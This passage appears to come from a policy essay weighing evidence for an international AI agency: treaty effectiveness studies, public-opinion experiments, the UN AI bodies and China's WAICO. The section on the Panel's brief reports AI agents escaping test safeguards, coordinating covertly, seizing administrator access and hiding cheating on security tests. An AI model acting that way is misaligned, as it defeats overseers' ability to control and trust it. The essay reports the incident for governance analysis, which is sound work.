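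Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises the results. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect on average. In those five fields, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Agreements negotiated through economic organisations such as the OECD had measurable effects, whereas those negotiated through UN agencies did not. Effects also tended to shrink as the number of negotiators grew.

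This is discouraging for anyone who wants the UN to create an inspection agency, because the agency's main job would be oversight. It also fits the earlier arithmetic, in which detection without punishment deters nobody. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, answered that question with "Not really."

The evidence does not firmly support that answer. Studies may find no measurable effect from a treaty because it had none, or because they were too few or too crude to detect one, and Poirier and Hoffman mention both possibilities. "Oversight" in a human rights treaty usually means a committee that reads governments' reports, which is very different from inspectors taking samples and sealing containers. States may also agree to penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, so enforcement clauses may partly be a sign of that intention.

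The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, with some studies finding that child labour increased after it. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them. An AI agreement without penalties could attract signatures for the same reason. Poirier and Hoffman also found larger effects at signing than at ratification or entry into force, and infer that negotiating a treaty may change what governments do. Governments may instead sign once they have already begun to change.

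Researchers have studied the NPT more than most security treaties. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. The treaty's effect is hard to measure mainly because states choose whether to join, and a country with no interest in nuclear weapons loses nothing by promising not to build them.

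Comparing a treaty's members with non-members can be badly misleading. Suppose that 20 of 100 states want the bomb and will pursue it whatever they sign. The treaty is joined by 5 of these states and by 75 of the 80 that don't want the bomb. Of its 80 members, 5 then pursue the bomb, or about 6 percent, compared with 15 of the 20 non-members, or 75 percent. Membership appears to cut the rate by a factor of twelve, even though the treaty has changed no state's behaviour.

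In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for differences between countries that ratified the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and those that did not. They used each country's known characteristics to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty by a given year, then matched members with very similar non-members and compared their behavior. In a given year, a non-member had an estimated 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons, compared with 1.14 percent for a member.

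CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, but not a final one. Matching can only account for factors researchers can observe, and a government that wants a bomb has strong reason to hide that aim. Tests by Fuhrmann and Lupu suggest that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Nobody can assign countries to the treaty at random, so the question may never have a certain answer. The NPT probably restrained some states, but how much is uncertain.

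The two studies can be reconciled, since one security treaty can work even if the average one does not. The NPT had unusual help from inspectors, both superpowers, and suppliers that agreed to withhold sensitive equipment from states outside the treaty. An AI agency could have inspectors and perhaps the suppliers' cooperation, but support from the two leading powers is much less certain.

An organisation can also survive while achieving little. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) classified international economic organisations from 1950 onwards. About 52 percent were alive, meaning they met at least once a year and made some progress towards their stated aims. About 10 percent were dead. The other 38 percent were what Gray calls zombies, which kept their offices open and held fairly regular meetings but made little progress. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, went dormant four months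 after its founding but held meetings until 1994, and did not meet in full again until 2012.

Gray attributes much of the difference to the staff. Organisations compete for able officials, and those that offer attractive posts in attractive cities and let officials make decisions are more likely to stay active. Geneva would help an AI agency attract staff, but the agency would be competing with AI companies for the same experts. Zombie organisations sometimes find another use. The Economic Community of West African States did little to liberalise trade, its original purpose, but later built what many observers consider Africa's most effective peacekeeping system.

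Economic treaties come out best in Hoffman's count, yet almost half of Gray's economic organisations are dead or undead. The two findings probably differ because researchers measure the effects of large working bodies such as the World Trade Organization and seldom study customs unions that never removed a tariff. Hoffman and colleagues could pool only existing studies, so even their wide search may have favoured treaties that had an effect.

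### Choosing what to compare

*Our WMD treaties are working* offers internationalists an encouraging base rate. It reviews agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including the Iran deal, and judges them effective in curbing the weapons' spread and use. Sovereigntists can cite NIPP (2026), in which an American defence think tank praises Dodge's history of a century of arms control. In that history, the United States repeatedly accepts limits in the hope that all sides will gain, while hostile governments use the agreements to seek an advantage over it.

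The two lists differ partly because they use different standards of success. The first standard is whether fewer states have and use terrible weapons, and the second is whether the United States came out stronger. A treaty that reduced the danger for everyone but took away an American advantage would meet the first standard and fail the second, even if nobody disputed the facts.

The choice of comparison group matters even within the history of a single treaty. All four scores below come from the NPT.

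| Group | Question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All members without nuclear weapons when they joined | How many have still not tested one? | All but one of more than 180 |
| The six found in breach by 2022 | How many have still not tested one? | Five |
| The same six | How often did the agency's own measurements do most to expose the breach? | Once |
| The same six | How often did UN measures end the programme for good, without a war, a bombing or a new government? | Never; sanctions helped to restrain Iran for a few years |

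Internationalists will quote the first row, which is too generous because most of those countries would never have built a bomb. Sovereigntists will quote the last row, but it counts only states that broke the rules and leaves out those that the rules may have discouraged. The last row also rests on just six cases, so one more or one fewer would change the percentage by a lot, and the score for Iran could change at any time.

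A fairer method is to choose cases that resemble the proposed body before looking at their results. An AI agency would most need to restrain the United States and China from doing something that each may badly want to do, and most of the NPT's members are irrelevant to that. Agreements that bound great powers are closer precedents, and their results varied with what those powers wanted. Washington and Moscow gave up chemical stocks they no longer valued. They kept several missile treaties for decades while each could inspect or watch the other. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. No international body in these cases forced a great power to give up something it was determined to keep.

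### A starting estimate for an agency and another for a laboratory

Suppose states have founded an AI agency with inspectors. Gray's figures suggest roughly even odds that it will stay active, if economic organisations are a fair guide. One might also give even odds that an active agency changes what ordinary members do, since Hoffman's average for security treaties is poor but Fuhrmann and Lupu's result for the NPT is good. Multiplying the two gives about a one in four chance that the agency stays active and changes what ordinary members do. A reasonable estimate could be as low as 15 percent or as high as 40 percent, but the 60 percent that the optimist in the earlier example took from history would be hard to justify.

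The estimate for restraining a great power against its will should be much lower, perhaps one in ten, and it stays above zero mainly because there are so few cases. If both Washington and Beijing wanted the limits and could check on each other, the missile treaties would be a better guide. Several of those held for decades, which would justify better than even odds of the limits holding for at least some years. The choice of base rate for an AI agency therefore depends most on what the two governments want. AI is also harder to measure than uranium, which should lower whichever estimate one starts from.

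A laboratory that only does research should be compared with other joint research projects rather than judged by any of these figures. Its members have to keep funding it, hire good people and agree on what to work on, but they do not have to catch or punish anyone. Joint research projects in basic science have done well. Besides CERN, Europe has a successful shared observatory in Chile and a shared laboratory for molecular biology, and both publish their findings.

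Joint projects in technologies with commercial or military value have had more trouble. In the 1960s several European governments founded an organisation to build a satellite launcher, but its rocket never put a satellite into orbit. Euratom, the European nuclear community, planned joint reactor research, but its members favoured their own industries. ITER, an international fusion project in France, was once due to start operating in 2016 and is now due to begin research in 2034. Europe's next attempt at a launcher, Ariane, succeeded, with France paying most of the cost and leading the work.

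A safety laboratory that published its results would resemble the scientific group. It seems more likely than not to produce good research, though companies might not use it. A catch-up laboratory is more like the rocket programs and less likely to succeed. Judging by Ariane's history, its chances would probably improve if one country took charge, but the laboratory would then be less shared.

An exclusive laboratory succeeds only if its members run good research and also stop the great powers from building a rival. If the research has a one in two chance of success and restraining an unwilling great power has a one in ten chance, the chance of achieving both is about one in twenty.

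## Surveys and experiments on who trusts international bodies

Since 2024, researchers have asked tens of thousands of people whether they would prefer national or international rules for AI. Most people can answer, though hardly any have worked out how often inspection bodies succeed. Support for international rules could come from fear of AI, in which case the most worried people should want them most, or from a general belief in cooperation, in which case people's views on working with other countries should matter more than their views on AI.

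### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in December 2025, asking them to choose between invented proposals whose features varied at random. Each proposal aimed either to make people safer or to promote innovation, was written by either governments or technology firms, and applied at either the national or the international level. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and picked one from every pair.

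The features of each proposal are combined at random, so any difference in how often people choose safety proposals must come from the word "safety" and not from something that tends to accompany it. A safety purpose raised the chance that people would pick a proposal by 12.5 percentage points, while an international level raised it by only 2.9 points. In about 43 percent of pairs, both proposals had the same level, so the level could not affect the choice. These figures imply that the international proposal won about 53 percent of the time when the levels differed, and that the safety proposal won about 61 percent of the time when the purposes differed.

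People would also give up international rules to get safety. On the same estimates, when governments write the rules, people would pick a national safety rule about 56 percent of the time and an international innovation rule about 47 percent of the time.

The averages hide large differences between countries. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the chance that people picked a proposal.

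| Country | Safety instead of innovation | International instead of national |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | +9.3 | +4.6 |
| China | +1.3 | −4.0 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +4.2 |
| India | +3.0 | +5.4 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | +7.0 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | +16.8 | +0.4 |

The safety figures for China and India and the American figure for international rules are small enough to be due to chance. Americans therefore showed no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Lundgren and Tallberg suspect that people in the two leading AI powers have their country's competitive position in mind, as people often do when they judge trade policy. Americans were also more evenly divided about international cooperation in general than Brazilians or Indians were, which may help explain the result.

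The two columns don't rise and fall together, which is evidence against the idea that concern for safety leads people to want international rules. Britons had the strongest preference for safety but only a modest one for international rules, while Indians barely preferred safety and wanted international rules at least as much as Britons did. Seven countries are too few to prove anything, but the same study also compared individuals.

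### Worry about AI, or belief in cooperation?

Before making their choices, people said whether they agreed that their country should work with others on global problems even if this reduced its sovereignty. Those who agreed clearly favoured international AI rules over national ones, while those who disagreed had almost no preference. Left-right ideology made little difference to any of the three choices.

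People also said whether they saw AI as more of an opportunity or a risk. Those who saw it as more of a risk cared much more about safety, but differed less from other people in their views on national and international rules. Internationalism and perceived risk were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, though worried people were, if anything, slightly less internationalist.

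This is the best evidence so far that a general attitude matters more to the public's choice of level than fear of AI does, but it is weaker than it looks. Lundgren and Tallberg assigned the features of proposals at random, but they could not assign people's attitudes, so an attitude may correlate with a choice without causing it. The question about cooperation also came right after three questions about AI. Some people probably had AI in mind when they answered it, in which case their "general" attitude was partly a view about AI. People who had just agreed that countries should solve global problems together may also have felt some pressure to make consistent choices a minute later.

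The question about risk was also the wrong one, because the case for an international agency depends on dangers that cross borders, and nobody asked about those. Someone may think AI is very dangerous because it will take jobs in their town, which is a reason for national rules.

Comparing the three areas of use is a partial substitute. Proposals' chances rose by 1.6 points in policing, 2.2 in the workplace and 5.0 in warfare when they were international. The same people answered all three sets of questions, so their general attitudes cannot by themselves explain why warfare was different. People apparently adjust their answers to the problem and want international rules most where the harm most obviously involves other countries. That reason is specific to one use of AI, although people might want international rules for any weapon for the same reason.

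People with more confidence in the United Nations had only a slightly stronger preference for international rules. This result is not directly comparable with the one for internationalism, because the researchers left out everyone at the midpoint of the internationalism scale, which widens the gap between the groups, but split the whole sample in the middle for the UN. They also asked about the UN only after people had made their choices. The results therefore do not clearly show that people who want international rules believe states ought to cooperate and care less about whether existing bodies work well.

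Internationalism may also affect whether people want AI regulated at all, not just the level at which they want it regulated. It correlated at 0.23 with the belief that AI needs regulation, while perceived risk correlated at only 0.11. Part of the first correlation may come from the questionnaire, because the questions on regulation and cooperation both asked people to agree or disagree, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read. With other attitudes and background held constant, people who saw a high risk still supported regulation clearly more than others did.

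### What Americans say, and how the question changes it

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted in March and April 2025. The researchers asked how important it was that a responsible body monitor the most capable AI systems, and 48 percent answered 10 out of 10, the highest rating. They then asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate such systems.

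The most popular answer was "none of the above". Of the respondents who named somebody, more than half chose a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. Private firms and the US government got moderate support. The question was about running AI, so the answers are more relevant to a shared laboratory than to an inspection agency.

Sargent and colleagues then estimated how people's attitudes related to their answers, holding constant age, sex, income and views on competition with China. Each extra point on the importance of monitoring went with about 23 percent higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", and about 12 percent higher odds of choosing the US government. Someone who rated monitoring at 10 had 2.8 times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership as someone who rated it at 5, and 1.7 times the odds of choosing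 the US government.

So Americans who wanted AI watched more closely were more inclined to trust several countries with it. Internationalism, which the survey did not measure, could produce this whole pattern, even though it looks like evidence of an AI-specific reason. Suppose half of 2,000 people are internationalists, of whom 80 percent value monitoring highly and 40 percent choose a multinational partnership. In the other half, the shares are 50 percent and 20 percent. Suppose also that within each half, valuing monitoring has no effect on the choice. Then 1,300 people value monitoring highly, of whom 420 (32 percent) choose the partnership, compared with 180 of the remaining 700 (26 percent), so valuing monitoring appears to affect the choice even though it doesn't. The figures are invented, but the correlation between internationalism and support for AI regulation in the seven-country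 study makes something like this plausible.

Sargent and colleagues treat an answer of "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some people may have meant it literally and trusted nobody on the list.

Concern about China, by contrast, made people more likely to choose the US government or private firms, and made no clear difference to support for a multinational partnership. The same researchers had found earlier that this concern does not depend on how familiar people are with AI, and they think it reflects the wider rivalry between the US and China. If so, members of the public who oppose international control are also applying to AI an attitude they formed about something else.

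Support for international cooperation on AI shrinks when a question includes a trade-off. Fathom, an American nonprofit that works on AI governance, surveyed 2,036 people in January and February 2026. According to Fathom's *AI Governance*, 83 percent supported slowing the development of AGI until people understood the risks better. Asked to choose between international coordination on AGI and full American control, 49 percent chose coordination and 41 percent chose control. Republicans were the only group that preferred control. In another question, support for international cooperation fell from 47 to 34 percent when it would require the United States to cede control, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026).

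Many more Americans want AI slowed down than would give up national control to achieve it. An inspection agency with real powers requires that sacrifice, so the 34 percent is probably a better guide to its support than the 47 percent, and polls that don't mention the sacrifice will overstate its support. In a real debate, people would also hear about the risks of keeping national control. Fathom's question did not mention what might happen if the United States and China both kept full control.

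Gallup found more support for a milder kind of cooperation. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 42 percent of Americans wanted their country to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 percent with a small group of its closest allies, and 14 percent alone. The broad coalition was the choice of 58 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans, but only 19 percent of Republicans wanted to work alone. Among all respondents, 79 percent also thought it important that the United States have more advanced AI than other countries. A laboratory shared among allies could satisfy both the wish for cooperation and the wish for an American lead. The answers about cooperation are not evidence of support for an agency with Chinese inspectors, which could not satisfy both.

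### Which agreement, and with whom?

For *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv asked 45,135 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China in the summer of 2024 to compare detailed proposals for a global agreement on AI. The proposals varied in how many countries took part, who wrote them, how they would be enforced and which problem they dealt with. According to the preliminary results, people preferred agreements with many members, agreements led by the UN, and agreements with some form of enforcement.

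The public prefers agreements with enforcement, UN sponsorship and many negotiators. Hoffman's review of treaties supports only the preference for enforcement, since treaties with UN sponsorship or many negotiators tended to have weaker effects. People may not know this, or they may care more about fairness than results. A treaty that 160 countries wrote together has a better claim to represent the world than one that the United States wrote for everyone.

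Respondents' fears did not match their choices very well either. When Gallego and colleagues asked which risks worried them, autonomous weapons and job losses came up most, but agreements to protect personal data did best in the paired choices. It is therefore hard to read support for an agreement as a direct response to the danger people fear most. The researchers don't know why the data agreements did best, but suggest that people may think international rules work better for privacy.

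Support for the UN or for "international rules" also doesn't show whom people would accept on an agency's board. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China. In both countries, people trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between. If both countries joined an agency, each public would have to accept inspectors, or at least votes, from the government it trusts least.

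People who supported international cooperation trusted a wide range of bodies more, including the rival, as did people who thought AI benefits society. The second finding fits poorly with the expectation that fear of AI will build support for international control. In the seven-country study, people who saw AI as a risk likewise tended to have less confidence in their government (a correlation of −0.26) and in technology companies (−0.37). Fear may increase the demand for rules while reducing trust in everyone who could run them, which may explain some of RAND's "none of the above" answers.

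### Trust in people and trust in institutions

Political scientists studied trust in international bodies long before they asked about AI. In *Trust in International Cooperation* (2012), Brian Rathbun distinguishes strategic trust from generalized trust. Strategic trust rests on information about a particular partner, for example that it would lose money by cheating. Generalized trust is a belief that others are mostly trustworthy, held before knowing anything about the partner. Rathbun argues that in the debates over the League of Nations, the UN and NATO, American leaders with more generalized trust were more willing to accept binding commitments to many countries at once.

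This reverses Keohane's theory, in which states build institutions because they lack information about one another. Rathbun argues that trusting leaders build them, while distrustful leaders, who by Keohane's reasoning should need them most, hold back. If Rathbun is right, some people will support an AI agency and others will oppose it because of a disposition unrelated to AI or to the record of international bodies.

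People who have confidence in their own government tend to have confidence in international organisations too. One explanation is that they know little about the UN and extend to it their opinion of the government at home. Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg argue that social trust, meaning trust in other people, contributes to both kinds of confidence. The seven-country study, which Tallberg also worked on, asked people how much they trust others, so researchers could check whether trusting people favour international AI rules without running a new survey.

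These dispositions do not fully determine people's answers, which also depend on how an institution is described. For *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli (2024) surveyed about 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021, randomly varying how they described a world government. When they gave no details, 48 percent supported it, counting each country equally. Support rose to 67 percent if the government would be democratic, 66 percent if it would deal only with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, and 69 percent if both were true.

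A change of about 20 points from a few words suggests that many people have no settled view on world government. It is less clear which words caused the change. The version about global issues also promised that national governments would keep control of everything else, and that limit may have reassured people more than the issues attracted them. In a later round in ten countries, Ghassim and Pauli used the coronavirus pandemic as the example instead, and support was almost the same, at 64 percent. The comparison is rough because the set of countries was different, but as in the test of replacing AI with another technology, changing the issue hardly changed the answers.

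Support was also generally higher in countries that were more populous, poorer, less free or less powerful. The United States was the only country where a majority rejected every version, with 70 percent against the one without details and 55 percent against the fullest one. These percentages exclude the nearly one third of the American sample who skipped the question. *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, by Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, reports an experiment in six countries in which opinions on UN reform likewise depended on people's political values and on whether their country would gain or lose influence. Some of the apparently principled belief in international institutions, or objection to them, may therefore be a guess about who would benefit.

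The results from China are puzzling. In 2019, about 71 percent of Chinese respondents supported a democratic world government for global issues, but in the 2025 experiment, Chinese respondents preferred national AI rules to international ones. Approving of an idea is easier than choosing it over an alternative, which may explain some of the difference. Opinions may also have changed in six years, and people in China may be careful about what they tell a survey company. But if both results are roughly right, people can support global government in general and still prefer national rules for AI, presumably because of something about AI or China's position in it.

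### Leaders, researchers and the people who write proposals

Leaders have more influence over treaties than most people in these surveys, and they may think differently. In 2022 Dellmuth, Tallberg, Jan Aart Scholte and Soetkin Verhaegen compared leaders in politics, business, the media and other fields with ordinary citizens in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. They asked about six international bodies, including the UN, the World Health Organization and the International Monetary Fund. Leaders had more confidence than citizens in all six bodies, and this gap appeared in four of the five countries. The researchers attributed it to differences in income and education, political values, attachment to one's own country, and trust in institutions at home.

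This gap did not appear in the choice between national and international AI rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had a higher education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 who had none of these. The first group cared less about safety and favored government authority more, but its preference for international rules was only 1.5 points stronger, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two results are compatible, because a well-paid professional need not be a leader in the sense of the 2022 study, and people can have confidence in the WHO without wanting AI rules to be international.

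In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 AI researchers who had published at the main machine-learning conferences, in a study published in 2021. The researchers had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national armed forces, Chinese technology companies and Facebook. The survey took place years before ChatGPT and before most calls for an "IAEA for AI", so those calls cannot have created the trust. Many researchers apparently already had a favourable view of international bodies when the later debate began. This is consistent with a general prior, though they may have acquired it by working in an international field and finding that it went well.

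This evidence is old, and newer surveys of experts have asked about other things. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts about the future of AI. Almost 70 percent expected frontier AI companies to be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035, and 75 percent expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over states. They also worried that companies would come to control the governments meant to regulate them. An expert who believes this could want governments to combine their strength in one agency, or could expect companies to capture the agency too, depending on how the expert views institutions in general.

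Even a perfect survey of the public would not show why particular authors propose or reject an agency. Suppose that 10,000 people support an AI agency, 500 of them because of facts about AI and the rest because of a general belief in international institutions. If one in 100 of the first group writes a detailed proposal, but only one in 5,000 of the second does, about five of the seven authors will have AI-specific reasons, although most supporters do not. Authors could also be more likely than other supporters to rely on the general belief, because the institutes that pay people to write such proposals may prefer to hire internationalists, just as some think tanks prefer to hire critics of internationalism.

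Authors also know far more than survey respondents do. A person who has three seconds to choose between "national level" and "international level" can rely on little except a general attitude, whereas Belfield made the chip agreement depend on how much compute dangerous models need. The public's answers are better evidence of how voters would first react to a proposal than of how its author arrived at it.

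### An experiment that could separate the explanations

In a better experiment, researchers would question people several weeks before mentioning AI, to keep views about AI from affecting the answers. They would ask how willing people are to share sovereignty, how far they trust others, and what percentage of international inspection bodies they think do their job. These should be separate questions because a person may like cooperation in principle but think poorly of its results.

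Later, the same people would read about a technology and judge four responses to it: national rules, a treaty between two powers, an inspection agency and a shared laboratory. Half would read about AI and half about another equally dangerous technology, such as engineered viruses. The researchers would also randomly vary whether the harm can spread to other countries and whether inspectors can reliably detect cheating. Some people would then read encouraging facts about past institutions, such as that only one country has left the NPT and built a bomb, while others would read discouraging ones, such as the finding that security treaties have no measurable effect on average.

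Suppose 60 percent of internationalists and 30 percent of everyone else support an inspection agency for AI when the harm crosses borders. If support falls to 35 and 15 percent when the harm stays at home, people are responding largely to facts about the technology. If it falls only to 58 and 28 percent, those facts hardly matter, and support depends mostly on whether someone is an internationalist. Replacing AI with viruses would show whether people care about AI in particular or about any technology with the same dangers.

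The accounts of past institutions would help answer a different question, whether support depends on how well such institutions have worked. If it does, people have a general belief in them that responds to evidence. If neither that record nor the facts about the technology change people's support, it looks more like loyalty. Researchers could test opponents the same way, by having them read that inspectors have found a reliable way to detect cheating in closed countries, or that Chinese companies have taken the lead, and seeing whether their opposition weakens.

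Such a study would have to be large. Researchers need about 8,700 independent answers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point effect. They need about four times as many, or 35,000, to detect a three-point difference between the effect on internationalists and the effect on others. A survey of the public could be that large, since Lundgren and Tallberg collected more than 128,000 choices.

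Such a study is not feasible with people who write proposals, because there are too few of them. Even if 200 agreed to take part and each judged ten proposals, the study could detect only effects of about six points or more. Most of them would also guess its purpose, and people with a published position have a reason to defend it. A cheaper method is to ask each writer, whether supporter or opponent, to write down now which discovery about AI would change their recommendation, and to ask them again once somebody has made that discovery.

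## The United Nations on AI, and how states have behaved

The UN's own advisers came close to stating such a condition in 2024. Secretary-General António Guterres had convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI the year before. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the advisers thought member states might need an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if AI's risks became more serious and more concentrated. For the time being, they recommended two lighter bodies instead of an inspection agency, one to assess the evidence and one to discuss policy. Two of the advisers, Chesterman and Hall, called for an agency in July 2026. Chesterman had already proposed one in a 2021 book, so their call does not necessarily mean that the condition had been met.

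### What the UN has built

Member states took up both recommendations in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. All 193 adopted it, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). In August 2025 the General Assembly created the two bodies by consensus, after Spain and Costa Rica led months of negotiations, according to CSIS.

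The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who write a yearly report on AI's risks and benefits and shorter briefs on urgent topics. The Panel covers only civilian uses. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly two-day meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes its format as "non-negotiating", meaning delegates compare practices and discuss the Panel's findings but do not draft treaties. The Assembly gave the Dialogue no new money from the UN's regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and help from existing UN offices.

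Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can inspect or punish anyone. The Panel cannot demand a company's records, and a government that ignores its findings faces no penalty.

The first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 people. According to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), the Panel presented a preliminary report there, and Guterres announced a pledge on child safety, a global fund for AI and a network to help countries build their skills. This is a lot for bodies less than a year old, but none of it limits what a frontier company may build.

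People who know the UN well expect little more for now. Tony Oweke, who helped to secure both bodies as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that members can review the bodies' powers only in 2027 or 2028. Any member can propose a new resolution before then. Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, said that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, would leave national governments to do whatever they can themselves and wants the UN to concentrate on cross-border problems, such as tracking AI incidents.

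### The Panel's brief on AI agents

On 21 September 2026 the Panel published its first brief, on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. It dealt mainly with a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Between May and July, agents that OpenAI was testing got past the test's safeguards and gained access to the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). They coordinated through an internal software tool not designed for communication, obtained administrator access, and hid their attempts to cheat on cybersecurity tests. Their activity also reached one of OpenAI's research clusters.

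The experts concluded that the people involved had overlooked basic cybersecurity. They worried more about training methods, which can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide it. Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a bad goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it to do so. All three conditions had occurred together outside a laboratory that summer.

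This is decent evidence for the people who gave the warning, because they named the conditions in advance. But evidence of the danger does not by itself show who should respond. Without a treaty, a national regulator could still require better cybersecurity, and OpenAI could change how it trains agents. The international part of the case is narrower. Agents run by a company in one country broke into systems in another, and no AI treaty obliged the company to tell anyone. The Panel also had no right to examine OpenAI's logs, so its account depended on what others chose to disclose. People who already favour an inspection agency will think inspectors could fill this gap, while sovereigntists will think American and Australian law should deal with it.

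### China's new organisation

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, ten days after the Geneva Dialogue opened, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and ten African states, as Stan reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026).

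Eight more countries joined WAICO soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Iran and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). WAICO had chosen Shanghai for its headquarters but was still settling its leadership and governance.

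The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation of states that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and is meant to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. These aims are broad, and none of them requires inspectors. In the essay for Völkerrechtsblog, which appeared eight days after the signing, the legal scholar Jianyun Huang wanted a much stronger body that would set binding safety standards, monitor compliance, run a shared pool of computing power and collect money from advanced members to transfer technology to poorer ones. It would still exclude military AI and respect each state's freedom over domestic policy.

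Many of WAICO's members have a simple reason to join. Camelli and de Mooij cite figures from the UN's telecommunication agency showing that more than 150 countries have none of the world's most powerful data centres. American and Chinese companies run over 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. WAICO offers developing countries 5,000 training places, according to *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. A government can accept that offer without holding any view on whether international institutions work.

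### What China gains from multilateralism

Chinese officials have taken much the same line since 2023. They backed international rules at the first AI safety summit (at Bletchley Park in Britain), in the General Assembly and at the Paris summit of February 2025. That September China's deputy foreign minister warned the Security Council against letting AI governance become a game for a club of rich countries, and condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers". According to CSIS, he clearly meant American export controls. WAICO was also founded as those controls tightened. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* presents the two as a contest between Chinese open development and American export restrictions.

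Three motives could explain this record, and each would favour a different kind of institution. A government that mainly feared dangerous AI would press for checks on whoever was closest to building it, including its own companies. A government that mainly wanted to protect its sovereignty would prefer bodies that work by consensus and carry out no inspections. A government that mainly wanted influence would found an organisation at home, fill it with countries that want something from it, and not mind if its chief rival stayed away. WAICO fits the last two motives much better than the first.

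China might still accept inspection. It has never had to say whether it would let foreign inspectors into its data centres, because the United States has rejected every global scheme. China's steady support for the UN might rest on principle, but a country that is behind in AI also has an interest in rules that reduce the leader's advantage. It would be possible to tell which matters more to China only if it took the lead.

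China has so far shown more interest in who sits on multilateral bodies than in binding rules, as have other states. In the talks that created the Scientific Panel, many developing countries insisted that states should have a say in shaping it, while Western governments mostly wanted independent experts chosen on merit. Many of the governments that wanted a say were using the UN to defend their sovereignty.

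Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi Jinping's 2023 initiative on AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He welcomed it rather than treating it as a competitor to the UN's own bodies, which suggests a general liking for international organisations, though a Secretary-General seldom criticises his hosts. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the same conference that WAICO could become a leading institution for global AI, and two months later he also signed a Nordic appeal for a different institution.

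### The heads of AI companies

Sam Altman has asked for at least three arrangements. In 2023 he wanted an inspection agency. On 2 July 2026, four days before the Geneva Dialogue was to open, he proposed in the *Financial Times* the US-led forum that Chesterman and Hall criticised for leaving out the UN. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" reports of incidents, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

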